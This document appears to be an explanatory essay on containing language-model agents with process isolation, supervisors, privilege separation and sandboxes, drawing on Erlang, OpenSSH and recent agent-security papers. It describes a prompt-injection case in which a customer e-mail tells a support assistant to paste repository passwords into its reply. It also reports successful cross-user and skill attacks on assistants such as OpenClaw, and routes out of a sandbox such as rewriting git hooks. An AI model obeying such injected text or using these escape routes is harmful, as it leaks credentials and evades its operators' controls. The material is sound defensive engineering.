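# Process isolation and supervised subprocesses for containing learned components

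## Processes, messages, supervisors and sandboxes

Process isolation is a way of building software so that a fault in one part does not damage the others. Each part runs as a process, a running program or part of one, with private state that other processes can affect only through defined channels. Anything that passes from one process to another is a message. Most processes are workers, which do the tasks. A supervisor starts other processes, monitors them and controls what happens when one fails, but does no task work itself. Ericsson built telecom switches this way in the 1990s, and its programmers assumed the code in them contained bugs.

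Engineers now want the same protection around learned components, the parts of a system whose behaviour comes from training, such as a language model or a neural network that steers a car. Nobody can confirm by inspecting such a component what it will do on a new input, so isolating it and having a separate process clean up after its failures looks attractive. How much protection this gives depends on whether models fail in the same ways as telephone software.

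### Actors and Erlang

The idea of a program as isolated parts that exchange messages comes from artificial intelligence research. *A Universal Modular ACTOR Formalism for Artificial Intelligence* (Hewitt, Bishop and Steiger, 1973) proposed building everything from one kind of object, the actor, and defining all behaviour as sending messages to actors. In the form the actor model later took, an actor that receives a message can send messages, create more actors and set how it will respond to the next message. Its state is private, and it can send messages only to actors whose addresses it has.

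In the original actor design, every actor has an "intention", a contract that checks whether the conditions for an incoming message hold, and can also have monitors that inspect each message on arrival. Hewitt and colleagues expected ordinary protection to follow from the design itself, but said that the issues "involving intent and trust" remained unsolved.

The programming language Erlang came out of telephony. Armstrong (2003), in *Making reliable distributed systems in the presence of software errors*, dates its beginnings to 1986, when he was trying to add concurrent processes to the logic language Prolog at Ericsson's computer science laboratory. His starting point is that large systems will probably always ship with errors in them, so the useful question is how such a system can still behave reasonably. He asks for four properties:

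1. Errors in a process stay inside that process.
2. A process does what it should do, or fails as soon as possible.
3. Other processes, including those on other machines, can detect the failure and the reason for it.
4. Processes share no state and communicate only by messages.

The rest of the design depends on processes sharing no state. If two processes share memory, or even a lock, an error in one can corrupt something the other relies on. Armstrong wants two processes on one machine to be as independent as if they ran on separate machines, so messages carry copies of data, never pointers to it. The sender does not wait for the receiver, because waiting would let a faulty receiver block it indefinitely. Delivery is not guaranteed, so a sender that needs to know whether a message arrived has to ask for confirmation.

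The principle of failing early predates Erlang. It comes from fault-tolerant hardware, where a processor should halt rather than carry out an operation that may be wrong. Erlang programmers know it by the slogan "let it crash". A worker that meets a situation its programmer did not foresee has no sensible way to handle it, and continuing may spread the damage. Another process should handle the recovery, preferably on another computer, because a program cannot repair the crash of the machine it runs on. Armstrong also found that recovery code tends to be generic, so the same supervisor can serve many applications with different workers.

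### A worker that crashes

Suppose a worker process translates processor instruction names into number codes. It translates "load" to 1 and "store" to 2, and it has no other rules. (Armstrong uses this translator to show why programmers should not write code for cases that the specification leaves out.) A supervisor starts the worker and links to it in a single step, so the worker cannot die unnoticed before the link is in place. A link works in both directions. When either process terminates, the run-time system, which is the program that executes Erlang code, sends the other an exit signal. A third process, the client, uses the translations and sets up a monitor on the worker. A monitor works in one direction, so the client is notified if the worker dies, but the worker is unaffected if the client dies.

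Now the client sends "jump". No rule matches, so the run-time system raises an exception. Nothing in the worker catches it, and the worker terminates. The supervisor receives an exit signal with the worker's identifier and the reason for the failure. An ordinary process would terminate on receiving that signal, which is useful when a group of processes can only work together. The supervisor, however, is set to trap exits, so the run-time system places the signal in its message queue as a normal message. The client also gets a message with the same reason, so it can stop waiting for an answer. The supervisor then starts a new worker and, depending on the restart strategy, may also restart some of the old worker's neighbours.

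A worker that hangs sends no exit signal, so Armstrong recommends setting a time limit that raises an exception when the worker exceeds it. A supervisor can also send the worker an exit signal with the reason "kill", which no process can trap.

According to *Processes*, a page in the current Erlang manual, a linked process receives an exit signal with the reason "noconnection" if the network between two machines breaks, although the process at the far end may still be alive. A supervisor that then starts a replacement may have two workers on the same job. Erlang also guarantees the order of messages only between one sender and one receiver. If one process sends a cancellation before another sends the instruction to act, the cancellation can still arrive after the action has begun.

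All this deals with failures that someone can see. Suppose the translator contains a typing error and answers "store" with 1. The run-time system raises no exception, and neither the supervisor nor the client receives anything unusual. In a silent failure like this, a process keeps running and returns well-formed but wrong results. Armstrong was aware of this gap. He writes that the run-time system cannot identify errors, which are departures from the specification, so the programmer must turn them into exceptions. He also allows for systems that do not work although no single component seems to have failed. For those he wants a written protocol between each pair of communicating processes, with run-time checks where code analysis cannot enforce it. A check on the form of the reply would still miss the translator's bug, because 1 is a legal reply.

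### Confinement and least privilege

A crashing translator means no harm. For programs that might, computer security has a tradition of its own.

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, described a customer who runs someone else's program, the service, on private data. Even if the customer gives the service access only to the data it needs, it can still harm him by not performing as advertised or by leaking his data to the program's owner. Bad output leaves the customer with evidence, but a leak generally doesn't. Lampson called the problem of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

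Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as writing a file into the owner's directory or sending a message to a process that the owner controls. Others are strange. The service can encode data in its bill, or open and close files in a pattern that another program detects by trying to open the same files. It can also vary how heavily it loads the machine, so that a program running alongside can read the data from the slowdowns. Lampson sorted these routes into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which were not intended to carry information. A designer may have to limit how many bits a covert channel can carry rather than remove it.

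A program cannot leak if it keeps no memory between calls and calls no other program, but Lampson calls this rule quite impractical. His workable version lets a confined program call another program that is also confined or is trusted. Something always ends up trusted, in his case the operating system, which he calls "the supervisor" in a sense unrelated to Erlang's. The trusted code of a boundary is all the code that must work correctly for the boundary to hold, and the trick with the files shows how a harmless-looking operating system service can break the boundary.

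In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder define confinement as giving a borrowed program access to data while ensuring that it cannot release that data. They also introduced the principle of least privilege to security engineering, which holds that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. The principle mainly limits the damage from an accident or error.

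The two traditions also overlap in their use of names to control access. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to use an object. Armstrong similarly requires process identifiers to be unguessable. A process needs another's identifier to send it a message, so security depends on which processes have which identifiers.

A sandbox applies confinement and least privilege to a whole program. It is a process, container or virtual machine, and something outside it limits its access to files, the network and credentials (the passwords and keys that open other systems). Because the limits are set from outside, the program inside cannot change them as long as the trusted code is sound.

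### Accidents and attacks

Supervision and sandboxing both put a boundary around a program, so they are easily confused. Erlang's designers built supervision to handle accidental faults. Accidents do not target a system's weak points, so rare faults stay rare, and a design that survives the common ones is a good design. Hostile code does target weak points, so an attacker can get in through a hole that an ordinary bug would hit once in ten years.

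Erlang processes do not overwrite each other's memory because the language gives them no means to do so. But an Erlang process can also run native code, which is compiled directly for the machine from a language such as C. According to the Erlang manual, the run-time system cannot force some of this code to stop, and badly behaved native code can still affect other processes after its own process has received the order to exit. This risk is tolerable for trusted extensions, but Erlang's process isolation would be a poor barrier against hostile code.

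A sandbox has a different limitation. It keeps a program off the network whether or not the program is working properly, but it does not detect when the program has been returning nonsense for hours.

A language model can require both kinds of protection. It makes mistakes, like any faulty worker, and an outsider can influence it just by writing to it, even if its developer and operator meant no harm.

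### An assistant with a mailbox and a repository

A language model takes in text and returns text. It cannot open a file or send an e-mail on its own, so it depends on a harness, an ordinary program that calls the model, passes on its requests and feeds the results back. The text the model receives at each call is its context, which serves as its working memory and usually holds the operator's instructions, the task and a record of what has happened so far. The harness also gives the model a list of tools, such as one for reading files and one for sending e-mail. When the model's output contains a tool call, which is a request in an agreed format, the harness runs the tool with credentials that the model never needs to see. It then adds the result to the context and calls the model again, until the model makes no more requests or the harness reaches a limit. A careful builder also keeps a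 session log, which records every event in the run, outside both the harness and the sandbox so that a crash of either cannot destroy it.

Tool calls and their results are messages in the sense used above. So is a file that one process writes and another later reads.

A small software company might use such an assistant for customer support. A customer writes that the export button produces an empty file, and the harness places the e-mail in the context. The model requests a search of the repository, reads two files, proposes a change and requests a test run. After the tests pass, the model writes to the customer that the next release will contain the fix. The system therefore needs permission to read the mailbox, write to the repository and send mail in the company's name.

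It can fail without anyone intending harm. The model may edit a function that resembles the faulty one. The tests still pass because none of them covers the export button, and the customer is told that the problem is solved. All of this can happen while every process runs normally and every message is well formed. The translator's wrong number was the same kind of failure, but here the error comes with a polite and convincing explanation.

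Suppose that the e-mail ends with a line telling the assistant to paste the repository's configuration file, passwords included, into its reply. The operator's instructions and the stranger's e-mail both reach the model as text in one context. The harness can mark which is which, but the model learns to follow the marking only through training, which doesn't guarantee that it will. A prompt injection is text in a model's input data that the model follows as if it were an instruction. Here the passwords leave in a reply, which it is the assistant's job to send, so the attacker has not had to break out of a sandbox or run code on the company's machines. In Lampson's terms, the reply is a legitimate channel, like the bill. His point about evidence also applies, because a thief won't report the stolen passwords the way a customer would report a broken export button.

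Supervision doesn't prevent this, because no process has failed. A sandbox that allows connections only to the mail server still lets the reply through. Least privilege works better, because a model without access to the passwords cannot paste them anywhere.

Some learned components do not handle language. A neural controller in a car or an aircraft, for example, turns sensor readings into steering or flight commands many times a second. Because its messages are numbers, a checker (a trusted process through which a model's messages must pass before they take effect) can compare each one with fixed limits, which is much easier than judging an e-mail. Stopping is harder, because the aircraft is still in the air when its controller halts, whereas halting the support assistant only leaves some mail unanswered. In Armstrong's scheme, a supervisor whose task has failed tries a simpler one. For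 an aircraft, that could mean handing over to a conventional controller that only keeps the wings level.

### What the method takes for granted

Supervised isolation relies on three assumptions that were reasonable for telephone switches, and a model puts each of them in doubt.

One is that failures are detectable. An Erlang worker should raise an exception when it meets a case its specification doesn't cover, and Armstrong complains of programmers who treat such gaps as an opportunity for "creative guess-work". When no instruction covers a request, a language model will often return a plausible answer that may look the same as a correct one.

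The method also depends on failure handling being predictable. An Erlang supervisor runs short, generic code and starts its workers from a known state, so an engineer can predict how recovery will go. A restarted model may respond differently to the same context, or repeat its mistake. If the supervisor is also a model, nobody can list in advance what it will do about a failure.

Finally, a person or program between two processes has to be able to inspect and judge the messages. Hewitt and colleagues' monitors and Armstrong's protocols both depend on this. For the support assistant, a checker can easily confirm that a reply goes to the address that wrote in and has no attachment. But the checker cannot tell from the e-mail whether the next release will really contain the fix, because that depends on what is in the repository.

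## Dividing a system with a model into processes

Isolation can only protect parts that run separately, so a builder first has to decide which parts of the system get their own process. Programmers of network servers faced this decision long before language models, because their programs read untrusted data while holding far more privileges than reading it required.

### The OpenSSH monitor

OpenSSH lets users log in to a remote computer. Its server needs superuser rights, which allow it to do anything on a Unix machine, for as long as a user stays connected. It uses them to sign with the machine's secret key and open terminals. The server also reads data sent by anyone on the internet, so a bug in the code that reads network packets could give full control of the machine to someone who hasn't logged in.

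Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, split the server into two processes. The child process handles all the network traffic and has almost no rights. It runs under a user identity that nothing else uses, and it can access only an empty directory in the file system. The parent process, the monitor, keeps the superuser's rights and carries out a short list of operations on request.

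At the start of a login, the monitor accepts only two requests from the child, one for the numbers that a key exchange needs and one for a signature. The monitor computes the signature itself and returns it, so the secret key never enters the child. After the key exchange, the monitor accepts only a request to check the user's name, and then passwords or other proofs of identity. If a request comes out of turn, the monitor terminates, which ends the connection. After a successful login, the monitor starts a new child with only that user's rights.

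A sandbox could not enforce this order. Provos and colleagues point out that a sandbox has no access to the server's internal state, so it has to allow everything a logged-in user might need, even when no one has logged in.

To split OpenSSH, the programmers changed only about 950 of its 44,000 existing lines and wrote about 3,000 new ones, after which two thirds of the code ran without special rights. The messy part was moving the session from the old child process to the new one, including the compression library's half-used dictionary. A three-process design would have avoided the move, but every login would have needed an extra process and extra copying of data, for a small gain in security. The two-process version would have limited the damage from several holes already known in OpenSSH, and from some that nobody knew about when the programmers wrote it. OpenSSH's documentation now calls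 privilege separation mandatory.

Applying the method to a system with a model means listing the operations that need special rights and the code that reads outsiders' input. No process should contain both. In the support assistant, the model reads outsiders' input, so the mailbox password and the repository token belong in other processes.

The pattern constrains a model less tightly than it constrains a login. A login follows a fixed order, so the monitor can refuse nearly every request at any given moment. A model looking for a bug may need to read forty files in an order nobody can predict. Its monitor therefore has to accept a much wider range of requests, and an attacker who controls the model can make any of them.

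### Taking the credentials out of the sandbox

*Scaling Managed Agents* (April 2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes how the company redrew the boundaries in a hosted service for agents. An agent, such as the support assistant, is a model that a harness calls in a loop with tools. At first the session log, the harness and the sandbox all ran in one container, so the harness could edit files directly and nobody had to design interfaces between services.

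If a container failed, its session was lost. If a session got stuck, the engineers could see only its stream of events, which looked the same whether the harness had a bug, the network had dropped a packet or the container had gone offline. To find out more, someone had to open a shell inside a container that often held a customer's data. Code written by the model ran in the same container as the credentials, so a prompt injection only had to get the model to read its own environment to expose them. An attacker with those credentials could start new sessions without restrictions.

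Anthropic separated the harness, the sandbox and the session log. The harness now calls the sandbox like any other tool, sending a name and an input and getting a string back. It writes each event to the session log, which survives if the harness fails, so a new harness can take over. A sandbox starts only when the model requests something that needs one.

The service keeps credentials from the model in two ways. For a code repository, it uses the access token to copy the repository while setting up the sandbox, then adds the token to the local settings for git, the version-control program, so that pushing and pulling work without the model handling the token. For other services, a vault outside the sandbox stores the tokens. The model sends its request to a proxy, which looks up the credential for the session and makes the call itself. The harness never receives any credentials either.

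The proxy works like the OpenSSH monitor, which signs without revealing the key. Anyone who copies the git arrangement needs to take more care, because a token in a repository's remote address ordinarily sits in a configuration file that any program in the sandbox can read. Anthropic says that its tokens are never reachable from the sandbox, but doesn't explain how. Even if the token stays secret, a model that can push without seeing it can still push a harmful change.

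Anthropic considered narrowing the rights of the model's tokens instead of taking the tokens away, and thought this relied on a guess about what a model cannot do with a limited token. That objection is fair, but a builder can do both. Narrower rights still help when the model misuses a service it is allowed to call.

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026), which names OpenSSH as one of its foundations, instead puts the boundary between the model's loop and the execution of its actions, running them as two operating-system processes. The agent process is wholly untrusted. It can only propose actions, which it sends to the engine process over gRPC, a standard way for one program to call functions in another. The engine process contains a validator that checks each proposal, the programs that carry out tool calls, and a component that saves the current state before a destructive action. Any child agents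 to which the agent delegates work are also untrusted. They cannot start children of their own or read their parent's context, and they can reach their siblings only through an orchestrator, a process that passes messages between the others.

The two designs differ in how they treat the process that runs the model's commands. In Managed Agents, that process is considered dangerous, so everything valuable has to be kept outside it. In Parallax, it is trusted, and safety depends on the validator in front of it, which stopped nearly all the attacks in Fokou's own tests. Parallax therefore has a lot of trusted code. A bug in any tool executor is a bug in that code, and the validator itself uses a language model for proposals that fixed rules and classifiers cannot settle. By comparison, the trusted part of OpenSSH was about a third of the program, and people could audit it line by line. However,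 a sandbox without a validator runs any command that reaches it. The support assistant can run tests in a sandbox and use a validator to check anything that leaves the company.

### The context as shared memory

Suppose the builder runs the mail tool in one process and the repository search in another, and neither can read the other's memory. The harness still adds the results of both tools to the same context. Once a stranger's e-mail is in that context, its text can influence every argument the model writes for the search tool. Contents of the repository can also turn up in anything the model writes for the mail tool.

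Despite Armstrong's rule against shared memory, the tools share the model's context, which a single sentence can corrupt.

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, looked for this weakness in four open-source assistants. OpenClaw is a widely used agent that runs on its owner's machine with access to files, messages and accounts. IronClaw is a security-focused reimplementation, Nanobot is a version with very little code, and NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox. In all four, tools that the model calls one after another share a single context, and none of the assistants has a policy for separating them. Separation happens only by accident, when a context gets too long and the harness replaces it with a summary. A shell script separates the programs it runs better, because they cannot read each other's memory and exchange results only through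 pipes or files.

This finding comes from a review of the designs. The attacks that Pirch and colleagues then ran mostly tested related boundaries, such as those between users' sessions, between skills (installable instructions, sometimes with programs attached), and around files and the network. They tried each of 16 attacks up to three times and counted it as successful if any attempt worked. All 16 succeeded against OpenClaw and seven against IronClaw. All four agents gave one user a secret that another user had told them.

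The results for NemoClaw are the most useful to a builder because they show that sandboxing a whole assistant does not separate the users and skills inside it. The sandbox stopped four of the five attacks on the host system, such as stealing credentials or overwriting the agent's code, but all five attacks on the separation between users and skills succeeded.

A better model helps somewhat. When the researchers ran IronClaw with GPT-5.5, it carried out the request for the other user's secret but blacked out the secret in its answer. Most of the other attacks that had worked on IronClaw still worked, so a builder can't treat a model's discretion as a boundary.

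A shared context can cause problems even without an attacker. Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024), in *ISOLATEGPT*, built an ordinary assistant that ran third-party apps in one context, and tested it with harmless combinations of apps. In one test, a user arranged a doctor's appointment and then booked a flight. The model passed details of his heart surgery and asthma to the airline app, whose description included a request for "personal user information". In another test, the model had instructions from a fiction app to be imaginative and from a diagnosis app to be factual. When a user reported fatigue and pain, the model gave the diagnosis as part of a story about a mysterious entity known as Fatigue.

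Pirch and colleagues propose giving each tool call a context with only the data it needs, and explicit channels for its inputs and outputs. A builder could also run each skill in a fresh context with few rights, or label pieces of text with their origin. They did not build or test any of this, but an earlier system had already tried something similar.

### A context for each worker

That system was IsolateGPT, which Wu and colleagues built as the isolated counterpart to their ordinary assistant. Each app runs in a separate process, called a spoke, with its own instance of a model and its own memory. A central process, the hub, receives the user's requests and passes messages between spokes. The hub and the spokes each have an operator, an ordinary program that handles the messages and isn't vulnerable to prompt injection.

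When a user wants to e-mail a report stored in an online drive, a model in the hub plans which apps the task needs, and the hub's operator starts the e-mail spoke. The model in that spoke determines that it needs a file, so the spoke's operator requests a file-retrieval function from the hub and receives the format for calling it. Spokes never communicate directly, so the hub relays the formatted request to the drive's spoke and later relays the answer back, with the user's consent each time.

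This stopped one ride-hailing app from adding $10 to a competitor's fare, which it could easily do in the shared context. It does not stop a malicious e-mail from taking over the e-mail app. Wu and colleagues aimed to keep such a takeover from spreading, not to prevent it. In a test with 1,598 attacks, about 20% succeeded against the ordinary assistant. Against IsolateGPT, 7.6% reached a permission dialog, always with a warning, and whether they went further depended on what the user clicked. The support assistant answers mail with no user at the screen, so an employee or a fixed rule would have to give permission.

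IsolateGPT's hub is a weak point. Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025) found in *ACE* that a malicious app could disrupt execution or hijack the hub's execution manager through the text it returned, and could steer the planner through its description. They attribute this to alternating between planning and acting, because each new plan then depends on what the apps have just returned.

In ACE, a model writes an abstract plan from the user's request alone, without having seen any app. The system then matches each step to an installed app and checks the completed plan against rules about where data may flow. The apps run only after this check, with barriers between them. In systems of this kind, an orchestrator schedules the apps and passes data from one to the next. ACE makes the execution follow the plan, so an app cannot add a step, though its output can still be false.

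This works well if the request comes from someone the system trusts. The support assistant's requests come from strangers, so the only trusted text is the operator's standing instruction. A plan based on that instruction could be to read the e-mail, write a bug report, look for the fault, test a fix and reply. This plan would cover the customer with the broken export button, but not a customer who reports two bugs and wants a refund. For the latter, the builder has to prepare another plan or hand the message to a person.

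*Quine* (Ke, 2026) relies on what an operating system already offers, whereas IsolateGPT and ACE add their own mechanisms. Each agent is a process under POSIX, the common standard for Unix-like systems. It gets its task as a command-line argument, reads its material from standard input, writes its result to standard output and exits with a number that signals success or failure. It can start other agents as child processes. When its context fills up, it can save its progress and replace itself with a copy that has the same task and an empty context. The operating system keeps each process's memory separate and can kill a process that uses too much.

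Ke reports exploratory tests but makes no performance claims from them. In one, agents had to find passages in long texts. Agents that read the text in pieces and renewed their contexts succeeded on all eight samples, while those that loaded the whole text at once failed on five. Renewing the context may therefore sometimes improve task results as well as security.

The design has gaps as a way to contain a model. Child processes share the file system by default, so a builder has to restrict access separately. Ke's description is also inconsistent about context, which matters most here. In one place a child inherits its parent's context history, and in another it starts with an independent context, which isolation requires. The task and the material travel through separate channels, but both reach the model as text, and Ke says only that the separation may reduce some risks of manipulation.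 The model also chooses the number that signals success, so that number is not much safer.

Ke also describes four limits of the POSIX model. Permissions control which files a process can open, but they do not select what matters for a task. There is no way to undo a failed attempt's effects while keeping what the agent learned from it. The operating system cannot see an agent's reasoning, and the scheme does not yet extend across machines. The first limit most directly affects where to draw boundaries, because a code worker with permission to read the whole repository still needs something to decide which parts go into its context.

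### Dividing the support assistant

These designs suggest that a part should get its own process if it holds a right that its neighbour must not have, if it would otherwise mix a stranger's text with something worth stealing, or if it has to survive the neighbour's crash. If none of these applies, a split only adds work. The support assistant, for example, doesn't need one model worker to read e-mail and another to write replies, because the second would have to see the customer's e-mail anyway. Reading mail and repairing code, however, should not share a context.

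| Process | What it holds | What it can reach | Whom it can message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Start-up settings and limits | Process controls on the host | Every process, to start or stop it |
| Mail gateway | Mailbox credentials | Mail server | Mail worker, with one e-mail; checker, with the sender's address |
| Mail worker (harness and context) | One customer's e-mail and the draft reply | The model | Checker |
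| Code worker (harness and context) | One bug report and the files it has read | The model | Sandbox; checker |
| Sandbox | A copy of the repository without secrets | Its own files, no network | Code worker, with results |
| Checker | Permitted message formats and the sender's address | Nothing outside the system | Both workers; both gateways |
| Repository gateway | Repository token | Repository server | Sandbox, with one fresh copy; checker, with results |
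| Session log | The record of events | Its own storage | Supervisor, on request |

Both gateways are ordinary programs. Every process except the sandbox can add events to the session log, but none of them can change earlier entries. The two workers may call the same model, as long as the model keeps nothing between calls and each harness sends only its own context.

The customer with the broken export button writes again, and the e-mail ends with the demand for the passwords from the configuration file. The mail gateway passes the text to the mail worker, which can write a reply or fill in a bug report with a few fields, such as the part of the product, the steps that cause the fault and what the customer saw. The checker confirms that the report has the right form and forwards it to the code worker, which starts with an empty context. The code worker looks for the fault and runs the tests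 in the sandbox. It returns a proposed change and one of three results: fixed, not reproduced, or needs a person. The checker sends the change to the repository gateway, which stores it on a separate branch for a programmer to review. Only the result goes back to the mail worker, which writes to the customer.

If the mail worker follows the stranger's instruction, it has no passwords to paste. It can copy the instruction into the bug report, since the field for the steps has to accept free text, and the code worker may then follow it. But the sandbox's copy of the repository has no password file, and the code worker can return only one of three fixed results, so it couldn't send one back. Someone still has to check the copy for secrets, because it would include any password that a programmer once typed into a test file or that remains in the repository's history.

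The proposed change can still contain any text, including harmful code. Dividing the system into processes sends that text to a reviewer instead of the customer, but it does not improve the code.

### Costs, and when one container is enough

Passing messages between processes adds little time. With compression on, a login took 0.777 seconds in the divided OpenSSH and 0.775 seconds in the undivided version, a difference within the measurement error. Extra planning and model calls take longer. Wu and colleagues found that IsolateGPT added less than 30% to the running time for about three quarters of their test requests.

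Dividing a system can also make it faster. Anthropic measured the time to first token, the wait between accepting work and producing the first piece of a response. It reports that after the change to Managed Agents, this wait fell by roughly 60% in the median session and by over 90% at the 95th percentile, which only one session in twenty exceeds. Previously, every session had to wait for its container to start and copy the repository, even if it used neither. Now the model can begin at once. These are the company's own figures, given without absolute times. They do not cover the rest of the task, during which a session that needs a sandbox still has to wait for one.

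Dividing the support assistant's work adds at least one handover and a second context to fill. A customer waiting for an e-mail won't notice a few more seconds, but the delay could be annoying in a live chat.

The engineering effort is harder to measure. Provos and colleagues had to clean up several interfaces before they could separate the parts of OpenSSH, and thought the program was better organised afterwards. Ke's whole system takes only about 5,700 lines because the operating system does so much of the work. But eight processes need eight sets of permissions, and a change to the form of the bug report now affects two workers and a checker. Some of the structure around a model also goes out of date. Anthropic had added resets to its harness because Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished tasks too early as it neared its context limit. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have this problem, so the resets became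 unnecessary. A boundary around credentials is more likely to stay useful than one designed around a particular model's weakness.

Dividing a system also risks making it worse at its job. IsolateGPT matched the ordinary assistant in benchmark tests of correctness. Both scored 100% on requests that used one or several apps and 95% on requests that needed apps to work together. This is encouraging, but both systems ran on GPT-4, the tests left little room for a difference, and the result may not hold for long repairs in a real repository. Anthropic says that choosing among many execution environments is harder for a model than working in a single shell, and that earlier models weren't capable of it.

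In the support assistant, the loss would come from the narrow channel between the two workers. Suppose the customer mentions that the export fails only for files with a comma in the name, but the mail worker leaves this out of its report. The code worker then tests an ordinary file, finds nothing wrong and returns "not reproduced". The builder can let the code worker send a question back through the checker, or let its harness fetch more of the conversation from the session log. Either change makes the repair more likely to succeed, but also lets more of the customer's untrusted text into the context that the division was meant to protect. No setting avoids this trade-off, so a builder has to try a few on real mail.

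Sometimes one container is the better choice. If a tool reads only text that the company wrote, has no access to secrets and does work that anyone can rerun, an attacker has little to use and a crash wastes only time. A prototype may also fit this description. Even then, it makes sense to keep credentials and the session log outside the container, because this fairly small change removes the two worst problems that Anthropic describes.

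The support assistant doesn't qualify for a single container because anyone can write to its mailbox, and those messages would share a context with the company's code and the permission to send mail.

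## Choosing and testing the strength of each boundary

After deciding which parts get their own process, a builder has to choose how strong each process's boundary should be. An Erlang process uses almost no resources and contains accidents. A separate computer also contains most deliberate attacks, but someone has to pay for and maintain it. The options in between differ mainly in how they use the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and network connections. A program has to request each of these through a system call.

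### From an Erlang process to a separate computer

| Boundary | Still shared with the neighbours | Trusted code | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erlang process | One operating-system process, with its files and credentials | The Erlang run-time system, any native code in it, the kernel | Contains a crash in one worker |
| Operating-system process under kernel restrictions | The kernel, and any files and connections the rules allow | The kernel and the program that sets the rules | Contains crashing native code; blocks forbidden files and connections |
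| Container | The kernel | The kernel and the container software | Hides the host's files and processes |
| Container with a user-space kernel | The host's kernel, but only indirectly | The user-space kernel and the part of the host's kernel it uses | Keeps direct system calls away from the host's kernel |
| Small virtual machine | The hardware, and any folders the user opens to it | The hypervisor, which divides the hardware between machines | Contains an attacker who controls the kernel inside |
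| Separate computer | The network and the services on it | The network equipment and those services | Contains hardware failures and attacks through shared hardware |

According to the Erlang documentation, a new process uses 327 words of memory, which is 2,616 bytes on a 64-bit machine. A server can therefore run a separate process for each incoming e-mail. When a process crashes, the run-time system can discard its private memory without damaging other processes' memory.

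Hostile code can easily get around the isolation between Erlang processes. All the Erlang processes in one run-time system run inside a single operating-system process, so the kernel gives them all the same rights. If the mail gateway can open the file with the mailbox password, so can every other Erlang process in that run-time system. Erlang code can also list the other processes and send each of them a "kill" signal, although Armstrong wanted process identifiers to be unguessable. Even an accidental bug can sometimes stop every process, including the supervisor. The run-time system never deletes atoms, which are Erlang's named constants, and it terminates when there are about a million of them, so a parser that turned words from incoming mail into atoms would eventually shut it down.

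Builders can keep Erlang's supervision and still use a stronger boundary. An Erlang process can start an external program and exchange data with it through a port. The port closes when the program exits, so Erlang code can detect a crash outside its own run-time system.

The kernel protects an operating-system process's memory, but the process normally has all the rights of the user who started it. Kernel restrictions remove some of those rights from the process and every program it starts. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that a harness can't do the same by checking tool calls, because it can inspect a command and its arguments before the command runs, but not the other programs that the command then starts. Even if the support assistant's harness allows only the command that runs the tests, a test can still launch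 any program.

*Sandlock*, a system for confining code that agents write, relies on kernel restrictions because the jobs can be very short. *Sandlock* (2026) gives the example of a 50-millisecond Python script, for which setting up a container or virtual machine could be disproportionate. The system is designed to start in under 10 milliseconds without administrator rights. The drawback is how much code must be trusted. An attacker who finds a bug in an allowed system call may be able to take over the kernel, and with it every other process on the machine.

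A container has the same weakness because the program inside it still shares the host's kernel. The container gives the program its own files and its own view of the machine, which is convenient for installing exact versions of libraries.

A container's start-up time also depends heavily on what goes into it. *Readie* (2026) attributes the long start-up of existing code sandboxes to loading libraries, packages and datasets, often from remote storage. Its system starts from a memory snapshot with libraries already loaded, which reduced both start-up and total running time in tests on 15,000 scripts. Some other fast designs let separate requests share live memory, which can weaken the isolation between them. The support assistant could then end up repairing one customer's bug in a sandbox that still contains data from another's. NVIDIA also wants builders to manage how long a sandbox is kept,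 so that code and secrets don't accumulate inside it.

A user-space kernel, of which gVisor is the best known, is an ordinary program that handles a container's system calls in place of the host's kernel. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment of agents, reports that gVisor added about 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a network connection and made sequential file reads roughly 20 to 40% slower. These agents waited 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each response from the model, so the delay hardly mattered. Slower file reads could matter more to the support assistant's code worker, whose test runs may read thousands of files. *Sandlock* also warns of compatibility problems with build tools that depend on the finer details of system calls.

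A small virtual machine, or microVM, runs its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break through the hypervisor. NVIDIA recommends this separation for agents but doesn't consider it mandatory. Some things also stop working inside a microVM. *SideKernel* (2026) compared five sandboxes for coding agents on macOS, including its own microVM, in 23 tests of what a user can do with them. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, while SmolVM, Microsandbox and Shuru each passed 12. The tests didn't measure how hard each sandbox is to escape. The products also have different purposes, so a low score may only mean that a sandbox wasn't built for this use.

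A separate computer comes closest to Armstrong's ideal, but it requires a whole machine's memory and start-up time. Even then, the two computers usually share services. According to InfoQ (2026), an agent can attack any package registry, code repository or internal service that its sandbox can reach. Ordinary programs carry this risk too, but an agent can also reason about how to exploit the service. If the support assistant's sandbox could write to a package server that the mail gateway also uses, moving the sandbox to its own computer would not remove that route to the gateway.

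### The Codex sandbox

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs commands on the programmer's own computer, where a strong boundary is particularly inconvenient. It uses the operating system's own restrictions, which are Seatbelt on macOS, Bubblewrap and Landlock on Linux, and access-control lists on Windows (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*).

OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains why the company didn't choose a container or virtual machine. Many developers have customized their laptops for their work over time, and recreating that setup in a container can take a lot of effort. Some of their work also depends on tools that run directly on the laptop.

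By default, commands can write inside the project folder, so Codex can edit source code without asking permission for every change. Within that folder, Codex's own settings and git's data directory stay read-only. The git directory contains hooks, which are scripts that git runs automatically on events such as commits. A command that could rewrite a hook could get its code to run outside the sandbox the next time the programmer used git.

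Commands can read almost everything the user can. Compilers and build tools need libraries and settings from outside the project, and OpenAI says that limiting reads to the project would break many ordinary workflows. But this means a command may also be able to read files with API keys, the passwords that programs use for online services.

Network access is off, so a command cannot upload those keys directly. It also cannot download a library, so many users will eventually want to turn the network on. Doing so weakens the main protection for the keys, because broad read access is only reasonable while a command has nowhere to send the data.

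NVIDIA is stricter about reading and recommends blocking reads outside the project. It also recommends protecting every configuration file, wherever it is, with no option for the user to approve an agent's change. NVIDIA argues that people who see many approval requests start accepting them without looking.

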